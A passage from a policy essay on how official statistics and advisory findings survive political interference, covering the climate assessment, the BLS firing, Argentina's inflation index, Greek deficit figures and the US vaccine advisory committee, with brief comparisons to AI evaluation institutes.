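Congress partly fixed the public access problem in December 2022 with the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act. The act requires federal agencies to also send the Government Publishing Office the reports they must submit to Congress, and the office posts them on a free public website. The office belongs to the legislative branch, so an agency can delete a report from its own site but does not control this copy.

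Once a report is in the repository, the law also generally bars the agency from removing it, or from changing it beyond technical corrections, unless Congress allows it by joint resolution. The publishing office must try to list reports that agencies have failed to submit, which makes a missed deadline easier to notice.

The fifth climate assessment reached Congress after the law took effect and appears to be the kind of report the law covers. However, the repository may never have received a copy. News reports about the deletions in July 2025 directed readers to NOAA's library without mentioning the repository, and NASA did not mention it either when explaining its legal position. The administration could also argue that the law applies to agencies and not to the White House council responsible for the assessment.

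Even if the law applies, it preserves only what someone has written and submitted. It gives the public no express right to sue over a missing report, and it does not replace the sixth edition's authors. It probably would not preserve the fifth edition's interactive atlas, which let people look up climate risks in their own county.

### Can a hollow report satisfy the law?

A hostile administration may find it safer to deliver a bad report than none. Before *Brennan*, appeals courts had refused to judge whether reports to Congress were detailed enough, since Congress could demand better ones. Armstrong could act because there was no report. The administration in that case told her it would meet the requirement with a series of 21 separate reports, and she noted that the Act doesn't dictate the assessment's form. An administration that delivered a thin report in November 2027 might therefore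 win a lawsuit it would have lost by missing the deadline.

A slanted report could be even harder to challenge. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists for a Climate Working Group, which wrote a report questioning the severity of global warming. A judge later ruled that the Energy Department had broken federal law in forming the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

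The Climate Working Group's undated draft, *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, proposes replacing the assessment and cites the 1990 Act as the reason. It argues that Congress asked for a report on all "global change", good and bad, and got one about climate harms. It also proposes renaming the assessment, excluding some emissions scenarios and letting the programme's director recruit some lead authors with White House approval. One reviewer objected in the margin that, from what they had seen, the assessments already covered most of the topics the draft called missing.

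The draft shows how a new team could follow the Act's wording closely and still decide much of the result by choosing the authors and ruling out evidence in advance. Its existence doesn't show that the administration adopted it.

The law could make this harder by requiring the report's authors to explain why they excluded a widely used scenario or dataset, publish the data behind their main conclusions, and answer public comments in writing. A judge can check whether they did these things without ruling on climate science.

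Outside review is probably the most useful safeguard, as long as the agency does not choose the reviewers and cannot stop them from publishing. The National Academies own and publish their *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023). If they found a future draft badly slanted, they could publish their criticism, and readers could compare it with the official text. Federal information-quality rules already call for peer review of major scientific assessments, but courts have generally not let outsiders enforce them. A review requirement would be stronger if it were written into the statute that creates the duty to publish.

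No clause can guarantee that leaders choose good scientists or that reviewers catch every error. Congress should not write the conclusions into law, since that would prevent honest corrections. It should not fix the format either. Árvai (2026), in *The National Climate Assessment is broken*, opposes Wielicki's appointment but also thinks the assessment needs reform, because communities need more examples of what has worked elsewhere. A law that fixed every chapter would block that reform.

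## Why do some official statistics stay credible after their chief is fired?

On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), hours after it published a weak jobs report. Five weeks later, the BLS published another weak report. Argentina's government, by contrast, replaced the official who ran the consumer price index in 2007, and the country then had no trustworthy official inflation rate for about nine years. Greek prosecutors pursued the country's former chief statistician for years, but his figures stood. The cases differ mainly in who controlled the calculation. In the United States career staff kept control, in Argentina the government took it, and in Greece an EU body had already checked and accepted the figures.

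### The report that cost McEntarfer the job

Each month the BLS asks more than 100,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ. Many answer late, so the BLS publishes a first estimate and revises it in each of the next two months. Once a year it corrects its estimates against tax records that nearly every employer files with its state.

The August 1 report put job growth in July at 73,000 and cut the totals for May and June by a combined 258,000. Buchwald reports in *Former BLS commissioner says firing her was a ‘dangerous’ step* that McEntarfer attributed the cut mainly to firms that had answered late. McEntarfer told White House economists that revisions that large tend to occur when the economy slows.

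Trump said the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad. He gave no evidence, and one of his own examples counts against him. He complained that the BLS had overstated job growth by 818,000 to help his opponent in the 2024 election, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). But the BLS itself announced that correction under McEntarfer in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, when it could embarrass the Democrats.

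The White House had a better argument about quality. A spokeswoman quoted by Treasury & Risk (2025) blamed the bureau's leaders for failing to raise response rates or modernise data collection. Response rates are a real problem. According to the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, rates for federal household surveys fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year between 2013 and 2023. But that decline began long before McEntarfer arrived, and while it is a reason to spend more on surveys, it isn't evidence that anyone faked a result.

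### Why the numbers kept coming

Dismissing McEntarfer could not change the July figure because she had not calculated it. Career staff collect and process the data, largely by computer, and past commissioners have said they saw the results only once they were final. McEntarfer briefed the White House Council of Economic Advisers on Thursday and the labor secretary at 8 a.m. on Friday, half an hour before the public got the report.

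Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, took over. He had already run the bureau for two years during Trump's first term, and he inherited the same staff and published methods. A new chief would have had to recruit or deceive many of those staff to falsify the figures. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, told Bloomberg Tax that whistleblowers would expose any real tampering (*Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, 2026).

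The staff also had dates to meet. A White House budget office rule, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, covers the jobs report and other leading economic figures, 36 in all according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. It grew out of a row in 1971 over how President Richard Nixon's officials had described unemployment data, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics explains. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) sets out the main requirements:

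- Agencies publish each year's release dates in advance and release figures only at set times of day.
- For monthly figures, they announce a planned change of method at least three reports before it takes effect.
- The president receives the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Anyone who gets them under embargo has them for at most 30 minutes.
- Other officials wait before commenting in public. The wait was originally an hour, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) changed its length.

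The jobs report follows a release calendar, so reporters would notice a missing report within minutes. The rule on changing methods would require a new commissioner who wanted a more flattering formula to announce it months ahead, while economists could still object. The report is also monthly, so interference has far less time to go unnoticed than it would with a climate assessment due every four years.

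The directive is vulnerable because the White House wrote it. The budget office can amend it, and one of the office's administrators can grant exceptions to most of its provisions. The US Chief Statistician (2024) announced a separate regulation that requires other federal agencies to support the statistical agencies' work, and FedScoop reported that departments had until December 10, 2026, to remove rules that impeded that work. A regulation is harder to change than a directive, but an administration can still rewrite it.

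Limits on early access also depend on the discretion of the people who get the early copy. On the evening of January 8, 2026, Trump posted a chart with figures from the next morning's jobs report. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026) notes that this data can move markets by trillions of dollars. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them" (Newsday, 2026), and an official told Fortune (2026) that the White House was reviewing its procedures. The post was a clear breach, but its figures matched the ones the BLS published 12 hours later, and there is no sign that Trump had altered the report.

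The first report after the dismissal came out on schedule on September 5, 2025. Employers had added 22,000 jobs in August, and unemployment had risen to 4.3%, the highest since 2021, according to the Associated Press (2025). The BLS also revised its June figure to a loss of 13,000 jobs. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Unemployment up as employers added just 22,000 jobs last month* (2025) reports that this was the first monthly loss since December 2020. A bureau that had given in to pressure would have been unlikely to publish these figures.

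### The fight over a successor

Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, chief economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Antoni had argued for publishing jobs data quarterly instead of monthly, which would have weakened the release calendar that had just protected the figures. Several Republican senators refused to meet him, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025.

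Publicity probably helped. The American Statistical Association found that at least 86 news outlets covered McEntarfer's dismissal in the first four days. It found only 11 articles, apart from public radio, on the removal of the education statistics commissioner, Peggy Carr, that February. It found about eight on Larry Greenfeld, who lost his post as head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics in 2005 after refusing to alter a summary of a traffic-stop survey. Far fewer powerful people depend on a traffic-stop survey than on the jobs figures, which investors and the Federal Reserve need every month.

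The second nominee, Brett Matsumoto, had worked at the BLS since 2015 and was on loan to the Council of Economic Advisers. He contradicted the president who had nominated him by telling senators he did not believe anyone had fabricated the bureau's data, the Miami Herald reported. In *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), he also promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the public would hear about it beforehand. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026, and he took office four days later, according to the bureau's *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*.

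A few hours before that vote, the BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). On December 4 it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also lowered the September and October totals by 78,000 jobs (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

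The Federal Reserve still uses the American figures, and anyone can still read them and compare them with the tax records. The figures do less well on the fourth test, which is whether people who contradict a finding face serious consequences. Trump called the numbers phony without offering better ones, and no rule required him to explain himself. He received some bad press and lost a nominee.

### Fewer staff, missing data and lower trust

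The bureau's resources have suffered more than its honesty. Bloomberg Tax reported in February 2026 that the BLS had lost about a fifth of its staff since fiscal year 2024 and that 13 of its 35 listed leadership posts were vacant. Some economists with doctorates were collecting prices. The Center for American Progress' *The Next Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner Must Restore Trust* calculates that funding fell by 22% after inflation between 2010 and 2025, so both parties had neglected the bureau before it lost those staff. The White House then asked for $580 million for 2026, down from $636 million.

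These shortages have already affected the data. Mutikani reports that the BLS collected fewer prices for its consumer index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. In Lincoln, Nebraska, price collection lapsed because the one employee who did it had died. The bureau could not survey households during a 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, so there is no US unemployment rate for that October. This is the first such gap in the bureau's history, and it is too late to fill it with a proper survey.

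Polls suggest that trust has fallen, though they don't agree on how much.

| Poll | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Statistical Association | Tend to trust federal statistics | 55% (June 2025) | 51% (September 2026) |
| SSRS | Tend to trust federal statistics | 53% (June 2025) | 47% (March 2026) |
| AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) | High trust in federal information on jobs | 25% (2024) | 15% (summer 2026) |

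The fall in the first poll is small enough to be chance. The third shows a much larger fall, but trust in federal information about health care and the environment dropped by about as much, which suggests a general loss of confidence in the government. SSRS found no significant change in how many people think federal statistics are accurate. The dismissal may well have done some harm, but these polls can't separate its effect from that of everything else that happened in those months.

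### Argentina's false inflation rate

Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, publishes the country's consumer price index. In early 2007 inflation was rising and a presidential election was due that October. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, pressed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, for the confidential list of shops where her staff collected prices. She refused, and the government replaced her with its own appointee.

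Bevacqua was a more useful target for the government than the head of INDEC because she controlled how staff calculated the index. McEntarfer never had that control over the jobs figures. Argentina's official inflation rate soon diverged from the price increases people saw in shops.

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist then studying at Harvard, wrote software that recorded the prices on supermarket websites every day and built an index from them. His paper *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) compares such indexes with official inflation in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela the two were close. In Argentina online prices rose by about 20% a year and the official index by about 8%. The close match in the other four countries makes the Argentine result convincing, because if supermarket websites were a poor guide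 to inflation, the method should have failed there too.

After three years, goods that cost 100 pesos would cost about 173 pesos at 20% annual inflation, but only 126 at 8%. Argentina had issued many bonds whose value rose with the official index, so a 100-peso bond would have grown to 126 pesos when it should have grown to 173, and the government kept the difference.

In 2011 Moreno also fined private economists, including Bevacqua, 500,000 pesos each (more than $100,000) for publishing their own, better estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began publishing an average of the private estimates. Their figure for 2012 was 25.6%, while the official one was 10.8%. Unions used private estimates in wage talks, and *The Economist* stopped printing the official rate. The official index was still easy to read, but outsiders could not check it and many no longer used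 it.

In February 2013, six years after the takeover, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for its inaccurate inflation and growth data. It had never censured a member in this way before. The IMF had little leverage, because Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and no longer allowed the fund's regular economic reviews. In 2014 the government introduced a new index, which many economists also distrusted.

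The index was repaired only after the government changed. President Mauricio Macri took office in December 2015 and put Jorge Todesca, one of the economists Moreno had fined, in charge of INDEC. The institute suspended the index, rebuilt it and resumed publication in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. The official poverty rate, which depends on prices, was below 5% when last published under the old government and 32% when first published after the rebuilding.

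INDEC still tells users to treat its data from 2007 to 2015 with caution, because later reforms could not recover the missing prices. Its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 when President Javier Milei's government postponed an updated index that was almost ready. The dispute was over timing, with no sign of false figures, but it shows that politicians still have a say over the method.

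### Greece's deficit figures

Greece's case began with false figures. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of national output, more than three times the figure Greece had reported that spring. Greece soon could no longer borrow at affordable rates, and in May 2010 it took emergency loans from other eurozone countries and the IMF.

As part of the clean-up, parliament made the statistics office independent of the finance ministry. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF for two decades, took charge in August 2010. That November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% Greece had reported in April. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had expressed reservations about the April data but accepted the new figure without any. It kept accepting Greek figures throughout his five years in the job.

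Eurostat's approval carried weight because it had gained stronger audit powers in 2010. Before that, it had published Greek figures for years, often with warnings, but had little power to inspect the accounts behind them. Member states rejected the European Commission's request for stronger powers in 2005, then agreed after the Greek crisis showed how much unreliable figures could cost them. An outside certifier is a weak safeguard if it can only read what a government sends it.

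Georgiou's critics accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsh spending cuts. The first rescue loans came three months before he took office, so his figures cannot have caused them, but prosecutors still charged him with a serious crime. Judges repeatedly dropped the case and more senior officials revived it, until it ended in 2019. In 2017 another court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the 2009 figures to Eurostat without a vote of his office's board, although the EU's code of practice makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its highest court had not explained why it refused to refer the question to the EU's court.

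None of these cases changed the deficit figure, which has stayed at around 15% through later routine revisions. Successive Greek governments used Georgiou's figures in their dealings with lenders while the prosecutions continued. The finding passed all four tests of survival, but Georgiou spent years in court over it, and future chief statisticians who find a larger deficit than ministers expected will know that.

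### What made the difference

Three cases are too few to isolate a single cause, but they do rule out some simple explanations.

| | United States | Argentina, 2007–15 | Greece, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the method | Career staff | Government appointees | An independent office under EU rules |
| Outside certifier | None | The IMF, late and with little leverage | Eurostat, with audit powers |
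| Rival data | State tax records and private payroll surveys | Online prices and private estimates | Very little |
| Who needed true figures | Investors and the central bank | Bondholders and unions | The lenders keeping the government afloat |

Argentina had the strongest rival data, but its official figures still lost credibility. Cavallo's index exposed the false inflation rate and gave people a better estimate to use, but it could not make INDEC correct the official rate. An outside certifier is not essential, since the American figures stayed credible without one.

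Market demand for honest statistics has a mixed record too. Argentina's bondholders wanted an honest index, but the government owed them money and saved by cheating them. It was also largely shut out of foreign borrowing, so it had less to lose. Greece could not pay its bills without lenders who insisted on figures Eurostat would accept. The effect of market demand seems to depend on whether the government needs something from the people who want the truth.

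Control of the method is the explanation that best fits all three outcomes. But the American case is a weaker test of it than it looks, because Trump fired the commissioner and nobody is known to have tried what Moreno did. At the BLS, the senior career staff who run the surveys hold jobs like Bevacqua's. The Center for American Progress found that more than a third of senior career posts were vacant, with the vacancies concentrated among staff who work on the employment estimates. A commissioner who wanted to change the numbers could start by filling those jobs, which would attract much less attention than firing McEntarfer did.

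### Which of these protections an AI evaluation has

An AI evaluation lacks the most useful thing the jobs report has, a regular series produced by a settled method. Nobody expects a report on Model K, the imaginary model from earlier, at 8:30 on a particular Friday, so its absence would not be news. Economists would probably notice an odd jump in the jobs series if the BLS quietly changed its formula, but if an institute quietly switched to an easier or harder test, readers would see only a new model's score, with no earlier figure for that model to compare it with.

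The British institute's estimate of how fast AI hacking ability grows is the closest thing to a regular statistical series on AI risk. But new models have already far exceeded its trend, so it would be hard to tell a real jump from a manipulated one.

Without a settled method, staff also find it harder to resist a new chief. A BLS economist can point to a published procedure and a rule that requires notice of changes. An AI evaluator often has neither, so a new director could lower every score by allowing models less computing power or fewer attempts, and give a respectable reason, such as saving money.

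An institute could easily copy the American safeguard of having scientists finalize and sign a result before the director or minister sees it, as the BLS does with the jobs figures. This would work less well in a small institute where the director helps design the tests.

No outside body like Eurostat has a legal right to inspect an AI institute's records and reject its figures. Outside evaluators exist, but they generally need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Cavallo didn't need anyone's permission, because supermarkets put their prices online. Outsiders can check an open-weight model just as freely, but the best data for checking an institute's assessment of a closed model belongs to the company that made it.

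Demand for accurate results is also divided. Insurers and the people who defend computer networks want to know what a model can do. A developer about to launch one would prefer a reassuring result, and so might its investors. A government counting on AI investment for growth could, like Argentina's, benefit in the short run from an official number that is too low.

Argentines also knew from buying food every week that the official inflation rate was false, but few people could tell from experience that an institute had understated how much an AI model helps someone make a weapon.

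## What happened to vaccine advice when the advisers were replaced?

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 of the government's vaccine advisers two months before President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Kennedy went further than Trump, who left in place the staff who calculated the jobs figures. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended 13 of the replacement advisers and restored the childhood vaccine schedule of May 2025, which remains in force. The committee has not met since the ruling, so it has issued no advice on new vaccines.

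### What the committee did

The surgeon general set up the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices in 1964, when new vaccines were arriving too fast for temporary panels to handle. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a vaccine for sale, the committee's outside experts advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get it and when.

A working group started reviewing the evidence while the FDA was still considering the vaccine. From 2010 the committee used a standard method called GRADE to rate how certain the evidence was. In 2018 it added a second framework for weighing benefits and harms alongside factors such as cost, fairness and practicality. After the review, members debated the evidence in public and voted, and the CDC director decided whether to adopt their recommendation.

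A vote therefore combined findings, such as how far a dose at birth reduces hepatitis B infections, with advice, such as whether every newborn should have one. Denmark does not routinely give the vaccine to all newborns, and a health secretary could reasonably ask whether the United States should do the same. But a secretary who also picks new people to review the evidence can change the findings along with the advice.

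### How the votes gained legal force

Under the Affordable Care Act, most private health plans must pay the full cost of vaccines that the committee recommends, once the CDC adopts the recommendation. The committee also decides which vaccines the government supplies through Vaccines for Children, a programme that serves about half of American children, mostly from low-income families.

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, filed in the lawsuit over the new members, counts 13 federal statutes and nearly 600 state statutes and regulations that refer to the committee. Some state rules let pharmacists give only vaccines the committee has recommended. These limits matter because pharmacies gave 62% of adult flu vaccines and 96% of vaccines against RSV, a common lung infection, in the 2025–26 season, according to figures pharmacy groups cited in a letter reported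 by Drug Topics (2026).

These links made the committee's conclusions hard to ignore. An insurer that disagreed with a recommendation still had to pay for the vaccine.

### From the dismissals to a new schedule

On May 27, 2025, without waiting for a committee vote, Kennedy told the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On June 9 he announced in the Wall Street Journal that he was "retiring" all 17 committee members, who he said had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern on any such panel, but the committee already required members to declare them and to abstain from the votes they affected. No statute required Kennedy to show cause for removing members.

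Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, and more in September and January. The health department praised the September appointees' "diverse expertise" in a statement republished in UNMC's *HHS, CDC Announce New ACIP Members*. The American Academy of Pediatrics argues that Kennedy's choices lacked the required qualifications and that many had publicly opposed vaccines.

The new committee took three votes in 2025 that became central to the lawsuit:

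- In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September it replaced the general Covid vaccine recommendation with individual decisions between patients and clinicians.
- In December it did the same for hepatitis B vaccine in babies whose mothers had tested negative. The American Academy of Pediatrics credits the earlier policy of vaccinating all newborns with cutting childhood cases from 16,000 a year to fewer than 20.

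The academy also says that the new members did not consult the relevant working groups or use either of the committee's frameworks. Avalere Health's *December 2025 ACIP Insights and 2026 Emerging Priorities* reports that in August 2025 the committee had barred representatives of medical societies, who had traditionally taken part, from the working groups. Anyone could still watch the votes, but it became harder to check how the evidence had led to them.

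The CDC director was the last official who could have refused to adopt the committee's votes, but the director, like the committee's members, had no protection from dismissal. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez to the post in July 2025, and the White House removed her in late August. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval.

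Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy, became acting director. On January 5, 2026, he signed a memorandum changing the childhood schedule after Trump had ordered a comparison with other countries, according to a press release reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *vaccines and global health the week in review* (2026). Fierce Pharma's *Judge pumps brakes on RFK Jr.'s vaccine overhaul* reports that the change ended routine recommendations for six vaccines. The health department had commissioned a scientific assessment to support it, but the committee, including the members Kennedy had chosen, had not voted on it.

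### *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*

The academy, which represents children's doctors, had sued in July 2025 with other medical groups over the Covid directive. They later expanded the lawsuit to challenge the new committee, its votes and the January schedule. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts granted much of what they asked for while the lawsuit continued.

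Murphy's ruling on the schedule was about procedure. He held that Congress required the advisory committee, ACIP, to be involved, so he did not have to decide how many vaccines a child needs. "The Government bypassed ACIP to change the immunization schedules," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Healthcare Journal of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Changes to U.S. Vaccine Advisory System*. The schedule went back to its May 2025 version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*.

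Murphy suspended the 13 members under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires panels of outside government advisers to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and suited to their work. The committee also had a membership plan, dated January 2024, which listed the kinds of expertise members needed and called for a wide search for candidates. Murphy found that only a handful of the new members had relevant vaccine expertise and that the department had skipped its own selection process. He concluded that "the full committee was tainted", YubaNet reports, so he also suspended the committee's votes.

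This law is a less reliable safeguard than Murphy's order makes it look. "Fairly balanced" is vague, and courts disagree on whether judges can enforce it. The appeals court that covers Massachusetts held in 2020 that they can, while the one in San Francisco refused in 2008 to apply the requirement to a group of trade committees. The membership plan gave Murphy a more definite standard to enforce, but the executive branch wrote both the plan and the regulations that required it. It amended those regulations in December 2025, so a later case could be decided under different rules.

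The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. It argues that the medical groups were not harmed in a way that lets them sue over appointments. It also argues that this kind of lawsuit generally requires a final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and that naming an adviser is not one. The American Academy of Pediatrics replies that its members have lost money on vaccines they could not use, and that the government failed to raise its second argument in Murphy's court.

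At a hearing on October 6, some of the three appeals judges seemed uneasy about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why suspending the appointees was legally authorised or justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Barron objected to the remedy, so the court could agree that the committee was unbalanced and still reverse the suspension. No decision was known as of early December.

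If the government won its appeal, that would not by itself restore the January schedule or the 2025 votes, because the government did not appeal those parts of the ruling. But the suspended members could return and vote for the same changes. The government would then have met the requirement it broke in January, and opponents would have to find fault with the new votes themselves.

### Why the committee stopped meeting

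The Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) begins, "A single district judge has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." With 13 members suspended, the committee has too few people to vote. The government says it cannot fill the seats because a court might block the next appointees too. By the October hearing, the committee had cancelled two meetings since the ruling, and a third, planned for later that month, was in doubt.

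The risk to new appointees is real, but the order doesn't forbid appointing them. Murphy declined to ban the committee from meeting and wrote that choosing a balanced panel was the department's job. Kennedy could have named vaccine experts through the normal process at any time since March.

The government also caused some of the delay. It waited six weeks to appeal and another six to ask for a faster hearing. The medical groups accused it of stalling, as Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports. Meanwhile, the charter the committee needs to meet lapsed because officials had missed a notice requirement. In May, CDC (2026) called this an administrative error and announced that it was re-establishing the committee. CDC's call for new members, *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Membership Nominations*, stays open until December 31, so the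 seats may well remain empty for more than nine months after the ruling.

None of this proves that Kennedy wanted an empty committee. His department also lost the ability to make lawful changes through the committee, and it has asked the courts to let the committee resume work. But a leader who distrusts vaccines loses less from a halt in the committee's work than one who wants to introduce new vaccines.

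The halt has mostly affected new products and new questions. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reports that the FDA approved a flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC had not said how doctors should use it. McCrear and Goad (2026), in *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?*, similarly report that the FDA's own advisers had chosen which variant the 2026–27 Covid vaccines should target, but the committee had not recommended who should get them.

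A 2016 law requires the committee to consider each newly licensed vaccine at its "next regularly scheduled meeting". If the committee doesn't meet, it never has to do this. In a letter reported by Drug Topics, pharmacy groups asked the department to require a minimum number of meetings a year, prompt votes after FDA approvals, and publication of the results. A minimum number of meetings would work like the fixed date in the climate assessment law.

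Even a full committee might not resume its old role. An executive order published in June 2026 directed the CDC and the committee to bring the childhood schedule closer to those of other developed countries. A new charter that month narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

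### Where the authority went

Medical societies had begun to offer alternative vaccine advice well before the court ruling. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which ran the country's main vaccine panel before 1964, published its own childhood schedule in January 2026 and kept the routine recommendations that the government had dropped. The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, reviews the evidence and publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions.

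States acted too. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and a group of north-eastern states set up a similar one. Some states rewrote rules that depended on the federal committee. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board, for example, voted to let pharmacists follow the recommendations of medical societies. By early March 2026, 14 states had filed lawsuits over federal vaccine policy, according to *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a series from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

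Major insurers promised to keep paying for the vaccines listed on the earlier schedule through the end of 2026. They had a commercial reason, since a vaccine usually costs them much less than a hospital stay.

| Who gives advice or pays | What they can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical societies | What they advise doctors to offer | They cannot make anyone pay |
| States | School requirements, pharmacists' powers and some insurance rules | State insurance rules generally do not bind employers that pay workers' medical bills themselves |
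| Private insurers | What they cover beyond the legal minimum | Their promise is voluntary and has an end date |
| Vaccines for Children | Which children get free vaccines | The committee must vote before the programme can add a new vaccine |

The last row shows that children in the federal programme have the least protection. They depend on the committee and the CDC, while a child with private insurance can get a vaccine because a society recommends it and an insurer has agreed to pay. CIDRAP's *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children* reports that the agency's inaction was delaying these shots by September 2026.

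Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told a conference that the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee, and called their advice a necessary "Band-Aid". The societies also lack the committee's legal powers. They have a financial interest too, because their members are paid to give vaccines, but publishing the evidence behind each recommendation helps with that problem.

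### Who followed which advice?

The evidence is better for institutions than for families. By early 2026 more than half the states had said they would depart from the new federal schedule for at least some vaccines. State legislatures considered about 400 vaccine bills that year. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reported in July that nine had become law and no state had abolished its childhood vaccine requirements.

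Pharmacies reacted quickly to the committee because they had little legal choice. In late August 2025, before the committee had voted on that season's Covid vaccine, the pharmacy chain CVS said that it could not yet offer the vaccine in some states and would need a prescription in others. It did so because state rules required its pharmacists to wait for the committee, not because it had changed its view of the vaccine.

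There is no good evidence yet on how much the upheaval changed vaccination rates. The January schedule lasted only ten weeks, and rates were already falling before Kennedy took office. About 95% of kindergartners had received the measles vaccine in the 2019–20 school year, compared with 92.5% in 2024–25, and nearly all of the 2024–25 kindergartners would have had their shots under the old committee's advice. The measles outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether the upheaval had an effect either. The large Texas outbreak began months before the dismissals, and although others started later, the January schedule still recommended the measles vaccine for all children.

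Confusion over vaccine advice is easier to document. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official who resigned over Monarez's removal, now advises doctors to check the agency's web pages against other sources, according to IDSA Reporter. A family that wants to follow official advice may get conflicting recommendations from the federal schedule, the state and the paediatrician.

### The risk in giving findings legal force

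The legal links to the committee protected its conclusions for decades, because officials who disliked one could not easily stop insurers and federal programmes from acting on it. Once Kennedy had replaced the members, the same links gave force to the new votes. Many rules in 49 states already referred to whatever the committee recommended, so nobody had to persuade those states to follow the hepatitis B vote. If the committee had been purely advisory, it would have had less influence before 2025, but Kennedy would also have achieved less by taking it over.

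American constitutional law makes this risk hard to remove. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered another health panel whose recommendations insurers must cover. The Court upheld the panel's power to bind insurers only because the health secretary, a political appointee, could dismiss its members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

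An AI institute would face the same trade-off. Suppose a law barred government departments from buying any model that the institute rated as dangerous. Model K's evaluators, in the earlier imaginary case, would then have real influence over purchasing. But a minister who replaced them could clear Model K for every department at once, and departments that still had doubts might find it harder to refuse. The law could limit this damage by giving legal effect only to ratings the institute reached through a process the law describes, such as a published trial with outside review. Murphy could restore the old vaccine schedule because the government had skipped a required step.

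Rules on members' expertise are also weak in a different way, because they let a court remove unqualified people but not appoint qualified ones. Murphy's order did not bring back the 17 dismissed experts, and Kennedy had no deadline for replacing the members the order had suspended. A law could keep the previous members in place until lawful successors arrive, or name another body to do the work if the seats stay empty for more than a few months.

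Leaving an advisory body without members would do more harm in AI than it has in vaccination. The May 2025 schedule is still a good guide to most childhood vaccines because the diseases and the vaccines have changed little. If a court restored an AI institute's findings from May 2025, they would describe models that hardly anyone still uses.

### Brazil's missing Covid totals

Courts can act much faster when a government hides a number that already exists. On June 5, 2020, Brazil's health ministry took down the website that reported the country's Covid figures. When the site returned the next day, it showed only the cases and deaths from the previous 24 hours, without the running totals or earlier data. By then Brazil had recorded about 35,000 Covid deaths. President Jair Bolsonaro said the cumulative figures did not reflect the country's current situation.

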